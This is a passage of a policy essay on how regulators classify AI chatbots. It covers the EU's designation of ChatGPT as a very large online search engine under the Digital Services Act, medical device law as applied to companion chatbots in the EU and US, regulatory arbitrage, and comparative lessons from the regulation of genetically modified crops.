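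A regulator's first decision on a category tends to last because companies organise their compliance work around it, officials reuse its reasoning, and a company treated more harshly than a similar competitor can complain of discrimination. Officials sometimes decide that a system needs regulation before they look for a definition that allows it, though their published reasons seldom show which came first.

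### Frames and analogies

In *Frame Reflection* (1994), the policy scholars Donald Schön and Martin Rein explained why people with the same facts can disagree about what to do. Each side has its own frame, an account of what kind of thing it is dealing with and what the problem is. In Schön's best-known example, from US housing policy, planners who saw a poor neighbourhood as diseased concluded that the city should clear it, while others saw it as a natural community and wanted to protect it. More data on rents or overcrowding would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which facts mattered.

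The American dispute over whether a companion chatbot is a product or speech is similar. One side sees a user's unhealthy attachment as a design defect, and the other compares it to a reader's love of a novel. Schön and Rein hoped that people in such disputes could learn to examine their own frames. A regulator has less freedom to do this than a legislator, because it can act on a frame only if a statute matches it.

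In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), the US legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard distinguish three kinds of legal uncertainty: whether and how existing law applies to a technology, whether applying it would serve the law's purpose, and which institution should decide. The possible responses are to extend existing law, write new law or rethink the whole regime. Extending the law usually involves an analogy, and Crootof and Ard warn that the choice of analogy can determine the outcome. People disagreed about whether the definition of a search engine covered ChatGPT. Even if it did, the duties imposed on search engines might do little about the harms of long conversations.

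Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and governance, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023), including a tool, a brain and a weapon. He describes five stages at which analogies have an effect: technology development, academic research on the technology, agenda-setting, policymaking, and the responses of legislatures and courts. An analogy can therefore influence a case long before a regulator starts considering it. Maas wants policymakers to choose analogies more carefully and notice what each one leaves out, not to stop using them.

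Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Digital Gorilla*. They argue that policymakers fall into an "analogy trap" when they fit AI into inherited categories such as product, platform or infrastructure. Each category brings its own rules, so the resulting laws overlap and often contradict each other. They see the same pattern in digital currencies. US authorities treat digital assets such as Bitcoin as property for tax purposes, as commodities under derivatives law, and as securities if they pass the test for an investment contract.

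Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors argue that the platform analogy leads regulators to treat AI output as a variant of user-posted content and to look for violations of individual rights. They say regulators then pay too little attention to what happens to public knowledge when one system answers questions for millions of people. They propose treating some AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, but without legal personhood.

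Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are right that a borrowed category can hide a harm, as Australia's online safety code does with emotional dependence. But their remedy is also an analogy, since it compares AI systems with states and companies, and a regulator could not use it to decide whether OpenAI has to publish a register of its advertisements. Overlapping categories are not always a mistake. A car is private property, a taxable asset and a source of pollution, and separate laws cover each without much trouble. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that policymakers often borrow old frameworks successfully.

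### Three years of debate over ChatGPT

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act regulates intermediary services, which transmit, store or help people find information that mostly comes from others. Its strictest duties apply only to online platforms and online search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

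In 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web, Vermeulen and Lemoine argued that this would make it a search engine under the DSA. OpenAI launched its search feature in October 2024. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that since 2024 the Commission, and OpenAI in its own transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines. These duties apply even below the threshold for the strictest tier, so the later dispute was mainly about that tier.

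Search engines must publish their EU user numbers at least every six months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives OpenAI's earliest figures, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest.

| Reporting period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
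| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025, and a Commission spokesperson said that officials were assessing it (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*). The next month, PYMNTS's *EU Wrestles With How To Apply the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT* (2025) described the Commission as struggling to decide whether ChatGPT was a very large online platform. In April 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt expected a decision within days (Chandler, 2026, *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*), but the decision took four more months.

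OpenAI calculates these figures itself, and PPC Land (2026) notes that the Commission publishes companies' counts without endorsing their methods. But 120.4 million is so far above 45 million that a different counting method could hardly have changed the outcome, so the Commission's difficulty was probably with the law.

### The options

The Commission could have decided that ChatGPT did not fit the DSA. The act divides intermediary services into three kinds. Mere conduits transmit information, as an internet provider does. Caching services keep temporary copies to speed up transmission. Hosting services store information at a user's request. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, told Jahangir that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the three. On that view, the EU would have had to rely on other laws, such as the AI Act and the GDPR.

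Another possibility was to regulate the chatbot as part of a larger service. In October 2025 the Commission said the DSA could cover a language model if a designated service integrated it. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X, which was already a very large online platform. This approach does not suit ChatGPT, because people mainly use it as a standalone service.

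The Commission could also have called ChatGPT an online platform, meaning a hosting service that disseminates users' information to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that custom GPTs meet this definition. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish for everyone else. Ordinary prompts do not qualify because other users cannot see them, nor do conversations shared by link, since ChatGPT has no public directory of them. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform. But OpenAI has not published the number of Europeans who use custom GPTs, so there was no public figure to compare with the threshold.

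Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests another reason to avoid the platform label. Platform law protects companies from liability for content their users upload, so the label could imply that a model's output is someone else's content. This risk was probably smaller than Stan suggests, because the DSA protects hosts only from liability for information provided by users, and OpenAI would still have had to persuade a court that its users, not its model, had provided the answers.

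The Commission eventually chose the search engine category, and its public explanation is only two sentences long. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission as saying that ChatGPT responds to queries "including by searching the web" and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The DSA has no "hybrid service" category, so only the search engine label has legal effect here. Lorente and Gardhouse use "hybrid" to mean a service that is both a search engine and a platform, whereas the Commission seems to mean one that both converses and searches.

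ChatGPT joined Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, which had been the only two services classed as very large online search engines. The European Commission has given OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. The company must assess and reduce the spread of illegal content and risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Fines can reach 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

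### Can a service that writes its own answers be a search engine?

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine by five features:

- It is an "intermediary service".
- It "allows users to input queries in order to perform searches".
- The searches cover, "in principle, all websites", or all those in a particular language.
- A query can be on any subject and can take the form of a keyword, phrase, voice request or other input.
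- It "returns results in any format", provided that users can find information in them related to what they requested.

When a user asks ChatGPT which candidates are standing in a local election, it can search the web and write a paragraph with links to its sources. Barata objects that only some of ChatGPT's features count as search. He would separate tools that help people search from services that deliver "elaborated answers", even when those answers draw on a search.

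The words "in any format" are hard to reconcile with that distinction. An EU cybersecurity directive of 2016 defined a search engine as a service that returns *links*. A 2019 regulation on online platforms changed "links" to results "in any format", and the DSA adopted the newer wording. So legislators had already dropped the requirement that would most clearly have excluded a written answer. Google and Bing now also put AI-written summaries in their results, and nobody argues that they have stopped being search engines.

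The EU's legislators returned to the subject in Recital 119 of the preamble to the AI Act, adopted in 2024. They wrote that a chatbot may be used to provide an online search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single output from different sources. The recital is not binding and cannot change a definition in another act, but it makes it difficult to argue that the legislators thought chatbots fell outside the category.

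ChatGPT's searches have gaps because website owners can opt out and OpenAI relies partly on other companies' search services. These gaps don't matter much, since the legal definition of a search engine doesn't require it to have its own index, and the words "in principle" allow for incomplete coverage. Even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of web pages, according to an estimate cited by Lorente and Gardhouse.

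It is harder to show that ChatGPT is an intermediary service. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University explains in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the law assumes an intermediary is essentially neutral towards content that others have produced, but a chatbot produces most of its output itself. Philipp Hacker and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that a language model is not a hosting service. They relied on a 2011 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that an online marketplace could lose a host's protection from liability if it actively promoted its sellers' offers, and a chatbot is even less neutral than such a marketplace because it writes the text itself.

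Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts and conversation histories, because users expect to find old conversations when they return and so implicitly ask OpenAI to store them. This may be correct, but it shows only that OpenAI stores what users type, while most of the concern about ChatGPT is over its responses.

A comparison with Google Search is more persuasive. The DSA expressly defines search engines as intermediary services without specifying which of the three kinds they are. If ChatGPT were excluded because it fits none of the three, Google might be excluded too, which legislators cannot have intended. The 2011 judgment also concerned protection from liability. Under the DSA, a company can lose that protection for a particular piece of content and still have to meet the act's duties on risk assessment and transparency. Bassini's concern about neutrality is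 therefore a good reason to doubt that OpenAI should be protected from liability for ChatGPT's answers, but a weaker reason to keep ChatGPT out of the intermediary category.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, and it answers from its training without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse think even this could count as search. A model learns from much of the internet and compresses what it learns into its parameters, and they cite research suggesting that it recalls many facts in a way that resembles looking them up in an index. They consider it too formalistic to exclude such answers just because the technology works differently.

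The DSA's wording counts against Lorente and Gardhouse when a chatbot has no web access. The definition of a search engine requires searches of websites, and a model answering from its parameters visits none and cannot find a page published yesterday. Its answers may be just as useful as a search engine's, but it produces them without searching. The DSA's rule for counting a search engine's users also refers to people who see "indexed" information, and Lorente and Gardhouse admit that this word is a potential problem for such a chatbot.

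Supporters of designation also argue from the act's purpose. Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi, in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), point out that the Commission took a "functional approach" to the term "provider" when it fined X in December 2025. They also cite research that found chatbot users click through to websites 95.7 per cent less often than users of traditional search, which threatens publishers' income. Lorente and Gardhouse find ChatGPT's risks about as serious as those of large platforms and search engines.

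These arguments explain why someone might want the duties to apply to ChatGPT, but they don't show that it meets the definition, which doesn't mention risk or market effects. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi write that designation depends on identifying systemic risks. Under the DSA, however, it depends only on the service's category and number of users, and the duty to assess risks comes after designation.

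### What happens to ordinary chat

The designation refers simply to ChatGPT, but it is based on user figures that count only people who used ChatGPT's search features. Stan, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives an example of the resulting uncertainty. A request for the names of local candidates should now fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though misinformation could appear in either.

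The Commission has dealt with mixed services before. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its messaging. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting posts to followers, which had 51.7 million users. Both apps separate private messages from public posts fairly clearly. ChatGPT has no similar separation, because it can start a web search automatically, even halfway through a conversation. A user might describe a bad week at work and get three replies based on the model's training, then a fourth that uses the web.

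Lorente and Gardhouse would therefore count every ChatGPT user as a search user. They say that ChatGPT searches in 46 per cent of prompts, but they cite a Forbes column whose title is about company culture, so the figure needs better support. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't settle how the duties apply to prompts where ChatGPT doesn't search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a different way to include ordinary chat. The DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and they see a case for counting the chat function as one. The argument is plausible because the same model writes both chat and search replies, and the search feature passes its results to that model. But "related" must have some limit, or designating one feature would bring in everything else a company connects to it.

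The scope of the duties matters because OpenAI has to address risks to mental well-being and to minors, which often arise in long personal conversations that involve no search. If the duties cover only search, OpenAI could assess how ChatGPT presents websites about suicide but leave out how it talks to a suicidal teenager. If they cover the whole service, the Commission could require changes to those conversations. Bassini mentions emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger as one possible change.

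Other duties are unclear because a chatbot may not have the feature they regulate. Very large services must offer users at least one version of their recommender system that does not rely on profiling. On a video site, this might be a list of the most popular clips. Bassini asks when a chatbot counts as having a recommender system. If ChatGPT suggests a restaurant because it remembers that the user is vegetarian, OpenAI might have to offer the user a version without that memory.

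### What the statute fixed and what the Commission could choose

The DSA fixes the categories, the threshold and the duties, and the Commission must designate any search engine that passes the threshold. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, observes that the first designations were straightforward, but that more recent ones have applied fixed definitions to services that have changed considerably. Criticism of the "analogy trap" is therefore better directed at legislators than at the Commission, which had no power to create a better category.

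Legal reasoning mattered most in interpreting three terms. The Commission had to decide that a written answer is a result "in any format", that a service that generates text can be an intermediary, and that ChatGPT is a single service despite its different functions. The wording strongly supports the first decision and allows the second. It gives little guidance on the third, which matters most for ordinary chat, and the Commission did not explain that decision in its public statement.

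The DSA sets no deadline for a designation, so the Commission also had some control over timing. It took ten months to make the designation after OpenAI first reported a figure above the threshold. Hajdari reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Trump administration has threatened to retaliate against countries whose digital rules target US companies. There is no public evidence that this caused the delay.

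Waiting longer could have had advantages. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some legal uncertainty is useful because regulators and companies learn by working out together what abstract rules mean in practice, and it warns against settling such questions too early. But the paper is about technical compliance with the AI Act, and its argument applies less well when waiting delays that learning. Designation gives vetted researchers access to OpenAI's data, a right that the AI Act does not contain, Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam told Jahangir.

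EU legislators could have passed a new law that dealt with conversation directly, as the companion chatbot laws in New York and California do. It might have created a category for general chatbots, with duties on emotional dependence, memory and accuracy. But the DSA took almost two years from proposal to adoption, and most of its rules did not apply until February 2024. The Commission can propose a new law but cannot pass one by itself. It could still propose one after designating ChatGPT as a search engine.

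One company can have several designations, as Google does for its search engine, YouTube and other services. If custom GPTs attract 45 million European users, or if OpenAI adds a public feed of conversations, the Commission could also designate that part of ChatGPT as a very large online platform.

The decision suggests how other chatbots will be classified. A chatbot that can search the whole web probably meets the same definition, while one without web access probably does not. The maker of a chatbot that meets it would owe the stricter duties once the chatbot had enough users. Search engine status can also bring benefits. According to Search Engine Journal, a Commission decision of July 2026 allows chatbots to qualify for access to Google's search data if they meet the definition in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large digital companies. That definition is almost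 identical to the one used in the earlier decision, but it refers to a "digital service" instead of an "intermediary service", which avoids the argument about neutrality.

No court has yet ruled on the Commission's reading. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations as very large online platforms, and the EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's case in November 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025). Amazon mainly argued that the additional duties violated its fundamental rights, so the judgment offers little guidance on what counts as a search engine. A company has a little over two months to challenge a designation, and OpenAI does not appear to have done so. The question may not reach a court until the Commission demands a change to ordinary chat and OpenAI objects, or until a rival chatbot company contests its own designation.

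## How far can a company choose its own category?

A company has the most influence over a product's legal category when the category depends on what the product is for, because the company largely defines that purpose. It has less influence when the category depends on what the product does or how many people use it. OpenAI could not have kept ChatGPT out of the EU's search engine category by calling it a writing assistant. Its statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis carries more legal weight, because medical device law starts from the maker's declared purpose. Courts and regulators have argued for years about how much such a declaration should count, mostly over products far simpler than chatbots.

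### What a company can change

Wording is the easiest thing for a company to change. A few words can alter an app's legal position while the software stays the same, as the three app store listings for the emotional support chatbot showed. The maker can also add a line saying that the app is not a medical service. Careful marketing can help under New York's 2025 companion law too, because the law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for other purposes.

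Splitting a product takes more work. EU law lets the maker put a depression questionnaire in a separate module and certify only that module. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device* advises AI companies to assess their features one by one for this reason. A split offers less protection in the United States. Martin and Peile, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, point out that the FDA can assess how one function of a product affects the device as a whole.

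A company can also block features, for example by training the chatbot not to name illnesses. Infermedica left functions out of its certified platform to avoid heavier regulation. A company can also choose where to launch, as OpenAI did when it kept ChatGPT Health out of the EU and Great Britain at first. Blocking a feature is the most likely of these changes to make the product safer, while a new slogan doesn't change the risk.

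### What the EU's Court of Justice has decided

The leading EU case was a dispute between two competitors. BioSemi, a Dutch company, made ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition in healthy volunteers, and BioSemi stated on its website that it was not for diagnosing or treating disease. Brain Products, which sold a similar system with medical certification, argued that ActiveTwo needed certification too because doctors could use it for diagnosis. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) explains that the Court of Justice disagreed and held that a maker does not have to certify a product as a medical device if it did not conceive the product for medical use.

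Advocate General Mengozzi, the Court's adviser in the case, had suggested a limit. According to William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices*, he thought a product whose very nature is solely medical should count as a device even if its maker doesn't describe it that way. He did not want objective factors alone to decide a product's category, because companies could then no longer sell equipment designed for research. The Court did not develop his suggestion, which would rarely apply to chatbots anyway because almost any system that can discuss depression can also discuss non-medical topics such as holiday plans.

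In the next major case, Snitem, the companies wanted their software classified as a medical device. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe medicines. A trade association and Philips France objected that some of this software already carried the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements and lets it circulate freely. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, the Court of Justice held that software has a medical purpose if it checks a patient's data against a proposed prescription to detect dangerous interactions or excessive doses. A program that only stores records does not, even in a hospital. The court repeated that the manufacturer defines the purpose, but it inferred this software's purpose largely from what it did. It also accepted that a product can be split into modules, and that only those that meet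 the definition of a medical device need the CE mark.

On 2 July 2026 the Court made a product's function a requirement separate from its stated purpose. Diagramm Halbach, a German distributor, had sold blank patient wristbands without checking whether they had a CE mark. The manufacturer's advertising cited statistics on medical errors and said that wristbands help staff give the right medicine to the right patient. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the Court required both that the manufacturer's statements about the product's use indicate a medical purpose and that the product be objectively capable of a medical function.

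The wristbands met neither condition. The statistics were background to a sales pitch, and the wristbands only identified the people wearing them. Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device* (2026) quotes the Court's remark that a nameplate or badge could do the same job.

Some lawyers read this ruling as deciding more than it did. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026) says the functional condition also stops makers from avoiding device law by leaving a medical purpose unstated, and Osborne Clarke similarly thinks that deleting medical language would not help them. DORDA's *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* tells chatbot developers that function counts regardless of disclaimers. But if a product must meet both the purpose and functional conditions, a chatbot with a medical function but no declared medical purpose does not meet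 the purpose condition. The wristband case could not test this point because the wristbands had no medical function.

EU regulators can look beyond the label to the maker's instructions, marketing and clinical evaluation, and the Court interprets the maker's statements from the recipient's perspective. A disclaimer in the terms of service is therefore unlikely to help if the company's advertising shows a user recovering from depression. However, the definition of intended purpose does not mention how customers use a product.

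The three rulings also don't settle whether the manufacturer is making a statement when its support chatbot tells a user that it can treat their depression. The company's software produced the sentence, but no employee wrote or approved it.

### What the FDA can use as evidence

US law also starts from the maker's intention but lets the FDA prove it with a much wider range of evidence. The regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) refers to the "objective intent" of those responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all show this intent. These circumstances include people using the product, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose that the company neither labels nor advertises.

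Skadden's *FDA's Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) adds training programmes and financial arrangements to the possible evidence. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists internal documents, claims the company never made public, and the "well-known uses and abuses" of a product. If staff at the support chatbot's maker called it "therapy for people who can't get therapy" in their emails, the FDA could rely on those emails, but the EU definition does not list them as a source.

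| Evidence | EU device law | US device law |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, instructions and advertising | Count if they describe the product's use | Can show intended use |
| What the product can do | Must include a medical function | Design can show intended use |
| How customers use it | Not a listed source | Can show intended use if the company knows |
| Internal documents | Not a listed source | Can show intended use |

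Under the regulation, the FDA will not conclude that a company intends a new use for its device solely because the company knows that health care providers use it that way. This limit applies only to devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification. It would not protect most chatbots, such as a companion app that has neither status and that the public uses without a doctor.

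The wording took six years to settle, as the title of FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* suggests. One commenter argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The FDA rejected this in the Federal Register (2021), quoting four Supreme Court justices who had observed that the statute says "intended", not "claimed". But they were dissenting in a 2000 case about whether the FDA could regulate tobacco, and the majority left the question open. Before the 2021 rule, The National Law Review noted that courts had, with very limited exceptions, judged a product's intended use by its maker's promotional claims. A company might therefore win in court if the FDA's only evidence was how customers used its chatbot.

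### Declared function and actual function

In *AI Companions for Mental Health*, Gennari and Palmieri (2026) compare EU and US law and argue that companion chatbots expose a weakness in both. Device law assumes that a maker can identify a product's function in advance and communicate it through labelling and marketing, but a companion chatbot's role develops through conversation. It remembers a user's fears and suggests ways to cope, and some users may come to rely on it because they face long waits for therapy.

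Gennari and Palmieri compare such a chatbot with a friend who happens to be a therapist. Two human friends usually notice when a chat turns into a consultation, but the change is much harder to notice with a chatbot, and the safeguards of professional care may never take effect.

They would keep intended purpose as a factor but stop it from deciding the matter alone. A regulator would presume that a chatbot needs health-related scrutiny, possibly as a medical device, if it showed a combination of these features:

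- It responds to distress, anxiety, trauma or self-harm with tailored guidance or reassurance.
- It sustains conversations that resemble counselling, for example by helping users see a problem differently.
- It adapts to earlier conversations or to the user's apparent state of mind.
- Users can be expected to rely on it instead of professional care, or alongside it.
- Vulnerable people, such as minors, use it or are likely to.

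The support chatbot would probably show all five, whatever its app store listing said.

Ostermann, Freyer, Verhees and colleagues similarly argue in *If a Therapy Bot Walks Like a Duck* (2025) that a chatbot that acts as a therapist should be subject to medical device law. Gennari and Palmieri would regulate companion chatbots without a medical function under other laws, as long as providers remained accountable for psychological harm.

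Gennari and Palmieri hoped that the Court of Justice would adopt functional criteria like theirs. The wristband ruling gives function a larger role, but as an extra condition a product must meet to count as a device. The Court would have to go further to bring in products whose makers avoid medical claims.

They also take encouragement from the European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok and from US jury verdicts against social media companies, both over addictive design. But none of those cases required reclassifying an app as a medical device, so the cases are better evidence that other laws can address a product's effects without changing its device status.

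### Problems with a functional test

A functional test would catch the most obvious evasion, because it treats two companies alike if they sell the same software, one as therapy and the other as friendship. The test is harder to apply to a general chatbot. Suppose a 16-year-old tells ChatGPT that she can't sleep before exams. ChatGPT suggests a calmer way to think about failure and asks the following week how the exams went. That exchange arguably has all five of Gennari and Palmieri's features, yet the same system also helps people with tax forms and computer code.

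Gennari and Palmieri do not say how many features make a chatbot a health product or how to weigh them, so a regulator could treat almost any capable chatbot with a memory as one. Splitting the product would not solve this, because the same model writes replies about exams and about tax, so there is no separate therapy module to certify. Martin and Peile's argument about ChatGPT Health could also apply widely. They treat the lack of guardrails against medical misuse as part of the product's design, but the same could be true of any general chatbot that discusses symptoms.

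Users can also give a product a purpose its maker never intended. In the 2025 study *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a researcher posed as a troubled teenager and tested ten chatbots. Only four were purpose-built and marketed as therapeutic support. The researcher instructed four others, two general assistants and two companions, to act as therapists. If sessions like these counted towards classification, a product's category could depend on instructions its maker had never seen.

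Makers also need to know their duties before launch. If the category depends on how people later use the product, a maker in the EU cannot tell whether to apply for a notified body's certificate. An app that launched lawfully in March could become an uncertified medical device by September without any change to its code or advertising. The maker might then have to withdraw it from people who had come to depend on it.

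### Foreseeable use and observed use

One reply is to judge a product by the uses a reasonable maker would expect at launch. The support chatbot's maker can predict that some people who talk to it every night will be in despair. It cannot predict every strange instruction, so the unpredictable ones would not count. Under this test, makers of dedicated companion apps would have a fairly clear idea in advance of how their products would be classified.

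It does less for general assistants, because it is foreseeable that people will discuss their mental health with them. *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* describes people already using these chatbots this way, although their makers do not intend them for clinical use.

Usage data could help separate occasional uses from major ones. OpenAI already counts how many people ask ChatGPT about their health each week. A regulator could require companies to measure how many conversations resemble counselling, but it would then have to decide whether to base the threshold on the share of users who have them or the number. Suppose 20 per cent of a companion app's 100,000 users treat it as a therapist, as do 0.1 per cent of a general assistant's 500 million users. A threshold of 10 per cent would cover only the app, even though the assistant has 25 times as many such users. A threshold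 of 100,000 people would cover only the assistant.

A company that faces duties only when it knows about a use has a reason not to look for it. Gennari and Palmieri identify this problem in California's SB 243, where several of the strongest protections apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor. The FDA's use of a company's knowledge as evidence could create the same incentive. A duty to measure how people use the product would reduce this incentive, but it would also reduce privacy because the company would have to analyse very private conversations.

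Duties could also grow with observed use, so that a product would not jump from no device regulation to all of it. Every chatbot might have to start with a protocol for users in crisis. If many people began using a chatbot for counselling, its maker would have to report serious incidents, and later provide clinical evidence. The Digital Services Act already works somewhat like this, since it sets stricter rules for search engines with enough users.

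Until 2021, if a maker knew customers would use its device for another purpose, US law required it to supply adequate labelling for that purpose. Under the current regulation, a product's intended uses may still change after it goes on sale.

Duties that grow over time suit general assistants better than duties fixed by a single decision at launch, because nobody can list all of an assistant's functions in advance. But they give the earliest users the least protection. A dedicated companion app can seriously harm someone in its first week, so its initial duties are better based on foreseeable use.

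### Regulatory arbitrage and changing the law

In his 2010 article "Regulatory Arbitrage", the US legal scholar Victor Fleischer described the practice as exploiting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. For example, a company might lease a machine on terms almost identical to buying it with a loan, because the law treats leases more favourably. Selling therapy software as friendship would be similar, since only the label changes. Removing a diagnostic feature changes the substance, so Infermedica's decisions look more like ordinary compliance than arbitrage, even though the company has said it wanted to avoid heavier regulation.

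Gennari and Palmieri write that AI companies often deliberately market their products as non-medical, a practice that earlier scholars called "skating the regulatory line". Companies have an incentive to do this because they avoid the cost of clinical validation. The closure of Woebot, one of the few mental health chatbots to have undergone such validation, was announced in 2025.

But their evidence about motive is thin. They cite lists of popular apps to show that some use methods from psychotherapy without being registered as medical devices. Those facts would fit both a company dodging device law and one that sincerely wanted to offer companionship. OpenAI's disclaimer for ChatGPT Health and the product's delayed launch in Europe are also documented, but the claim that OpenAI chose the wording to stay out of the device category is an inference. Internal documents could settle the question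 in either case.

Self-driving cars are a better documented example of a company contesting its category and then moving to another state. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco without the state permit for autonomous vehicles. It argued publicly that its cars were not "autonomous" under California's definition because a person still had to monitor them. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona, which required no such permit. California's permit would have required Uber to report crashes and occasions when a human had to take over. Uber may have wanted to avoid those reports, but that is again an inference.

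Arbitrage takes advantage of the law as it stands, but some companies need the law to change. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry describe companies that make changing the law a significant part of their business plan. One of their main examples is Uber, which launched its original ride service in cities where it was arguably illegal and then enlisted customers to defend it.

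Google, which was developing self-driving cars, lobbied Nevada to authorise them, and in 2011 the state became the first in the US to pass such a law. A driverless car business could hardly have grown without such laws. OpenAI's support for California's SB 1119 is different, because ChatGPT was already lawfully on sale and the new law added to OpenAI's duties.

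## Why do countries reach different answers?

Companies sell much the same chatbots around the world, so corporate strategy cannot fully explain why California regulates a chatbot's relationship with its user while Australia regulates the content it can produce. In the AI cases so far, older statutes and the remit of the first agency to act explain much of why governments chose the categories they did. Deaths and lawsuits explain more about when governments acted than about which category they chose. Culture, economic interest and constitutional law probably matter too, but their effects are hard to separate because few countries have acted and some have learned from others.

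Each explanation makes a prediction that evidence could contradict:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Inherited statutes | Countries with similar older laws choose similar categories, and a new statute changes the category |
| Mandate of the first agency to act | The category comes from a law that this agency enforces, even if it misses the main harm |
| Triggering event | Rules follow a widely reported harm and target that harm |
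| Political and legal culture | A country handles very different technologies in similar ways |
| Economic interest and lobbying | Countries are lenient with industries they profit from, and rules soften after companies object |
| Constitutional limits | Lawmakers avoid categories that their courts would strike down |

### Genetically modified crops: product or process

Researchers have tested most of these explanations on genetically modified crops, which governments began to regulate in the 1980s. Some maize, for example, has an added bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insects. A regulator can treat this maize as a product, applying the laws that cover any other maize and asking whether it is safe to grow and eat. Or it can regulate the process of genetic engineering and require special approval because of how scientists made the maize.

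The United States chose to regulate genetically modified organisms according to the characteristics of the product. The Coordinated Framework, a 1986 White House policy, divided these organisms among three existing agencies and directed them to apply existing laws. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, based its rules on the process used to make the organisms. Its 1990 directive required anyone who wanted to release a modified organism into the environment to submit a risk assessment first.

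AI law involves a similar choice between classifying software by its purpose and by how it works. Whether medical device law covers a triage tool depends mainly on the tool's purpose, whereas coverage under the EU's AI Act depends first on how the software works. The parallel is imperfect because the Act then classifies the systems it covers largely by use.

### Jasanoff on political culture

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and public policy, compared how the United States, Britain and Germany approached biotechnology in her 1995 chapter *Product, process, or programme*. American officials saw it as a series of products. British officials saw it as a new process that nobody yet understood well enough to declare safe. Germans saw it as a programme that combined science and technology with state power, and they wanted a specific law on genetic engineering to control it.

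*In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) extended the comparison to abortion, fertility treatment and stem cells. Jasanoff attributes the differences to political culture, meaning a country's settled ways of making and justifying binding decisions. In the United States, companies usually try things first and courts deal with complaints afterwards. Britain lets expert bodies decide case by case within a legal framework. Germany prefers clear rules that leave officials and companies little discretion.

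Fertility treatment fitted this pattern well when Jasanoff wrote. Private American clinics largely decided for themselves which embryo tests to offer. In Britain, a national authority licensed clinics and set limits. German law banned surrogacy and required clinics to implant every embryo in the woman who supplied the egg, so there were no spare embryos to argue about.

Stem cell research is a harder test for a theory of culture because Britain and the United States swapped positions. Britain, which was wary of modified crops, allowed research on embryos up to about 14 days old. The United States, which welcomed modified crops, limited federal funding to stem cell lines that already existed in August 2001. Jasanoff argues that the British public trusted the authority overseeing embryo research but had lost trust in the government's food experts. She attributes the American limit to President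 George W. Bush's need to keep anti-abortion voters, not to general American caution. She may be right, but a theory of culture becomes hard to disprove if its defenders can use electoral politics to explain a case that doesn't fit.

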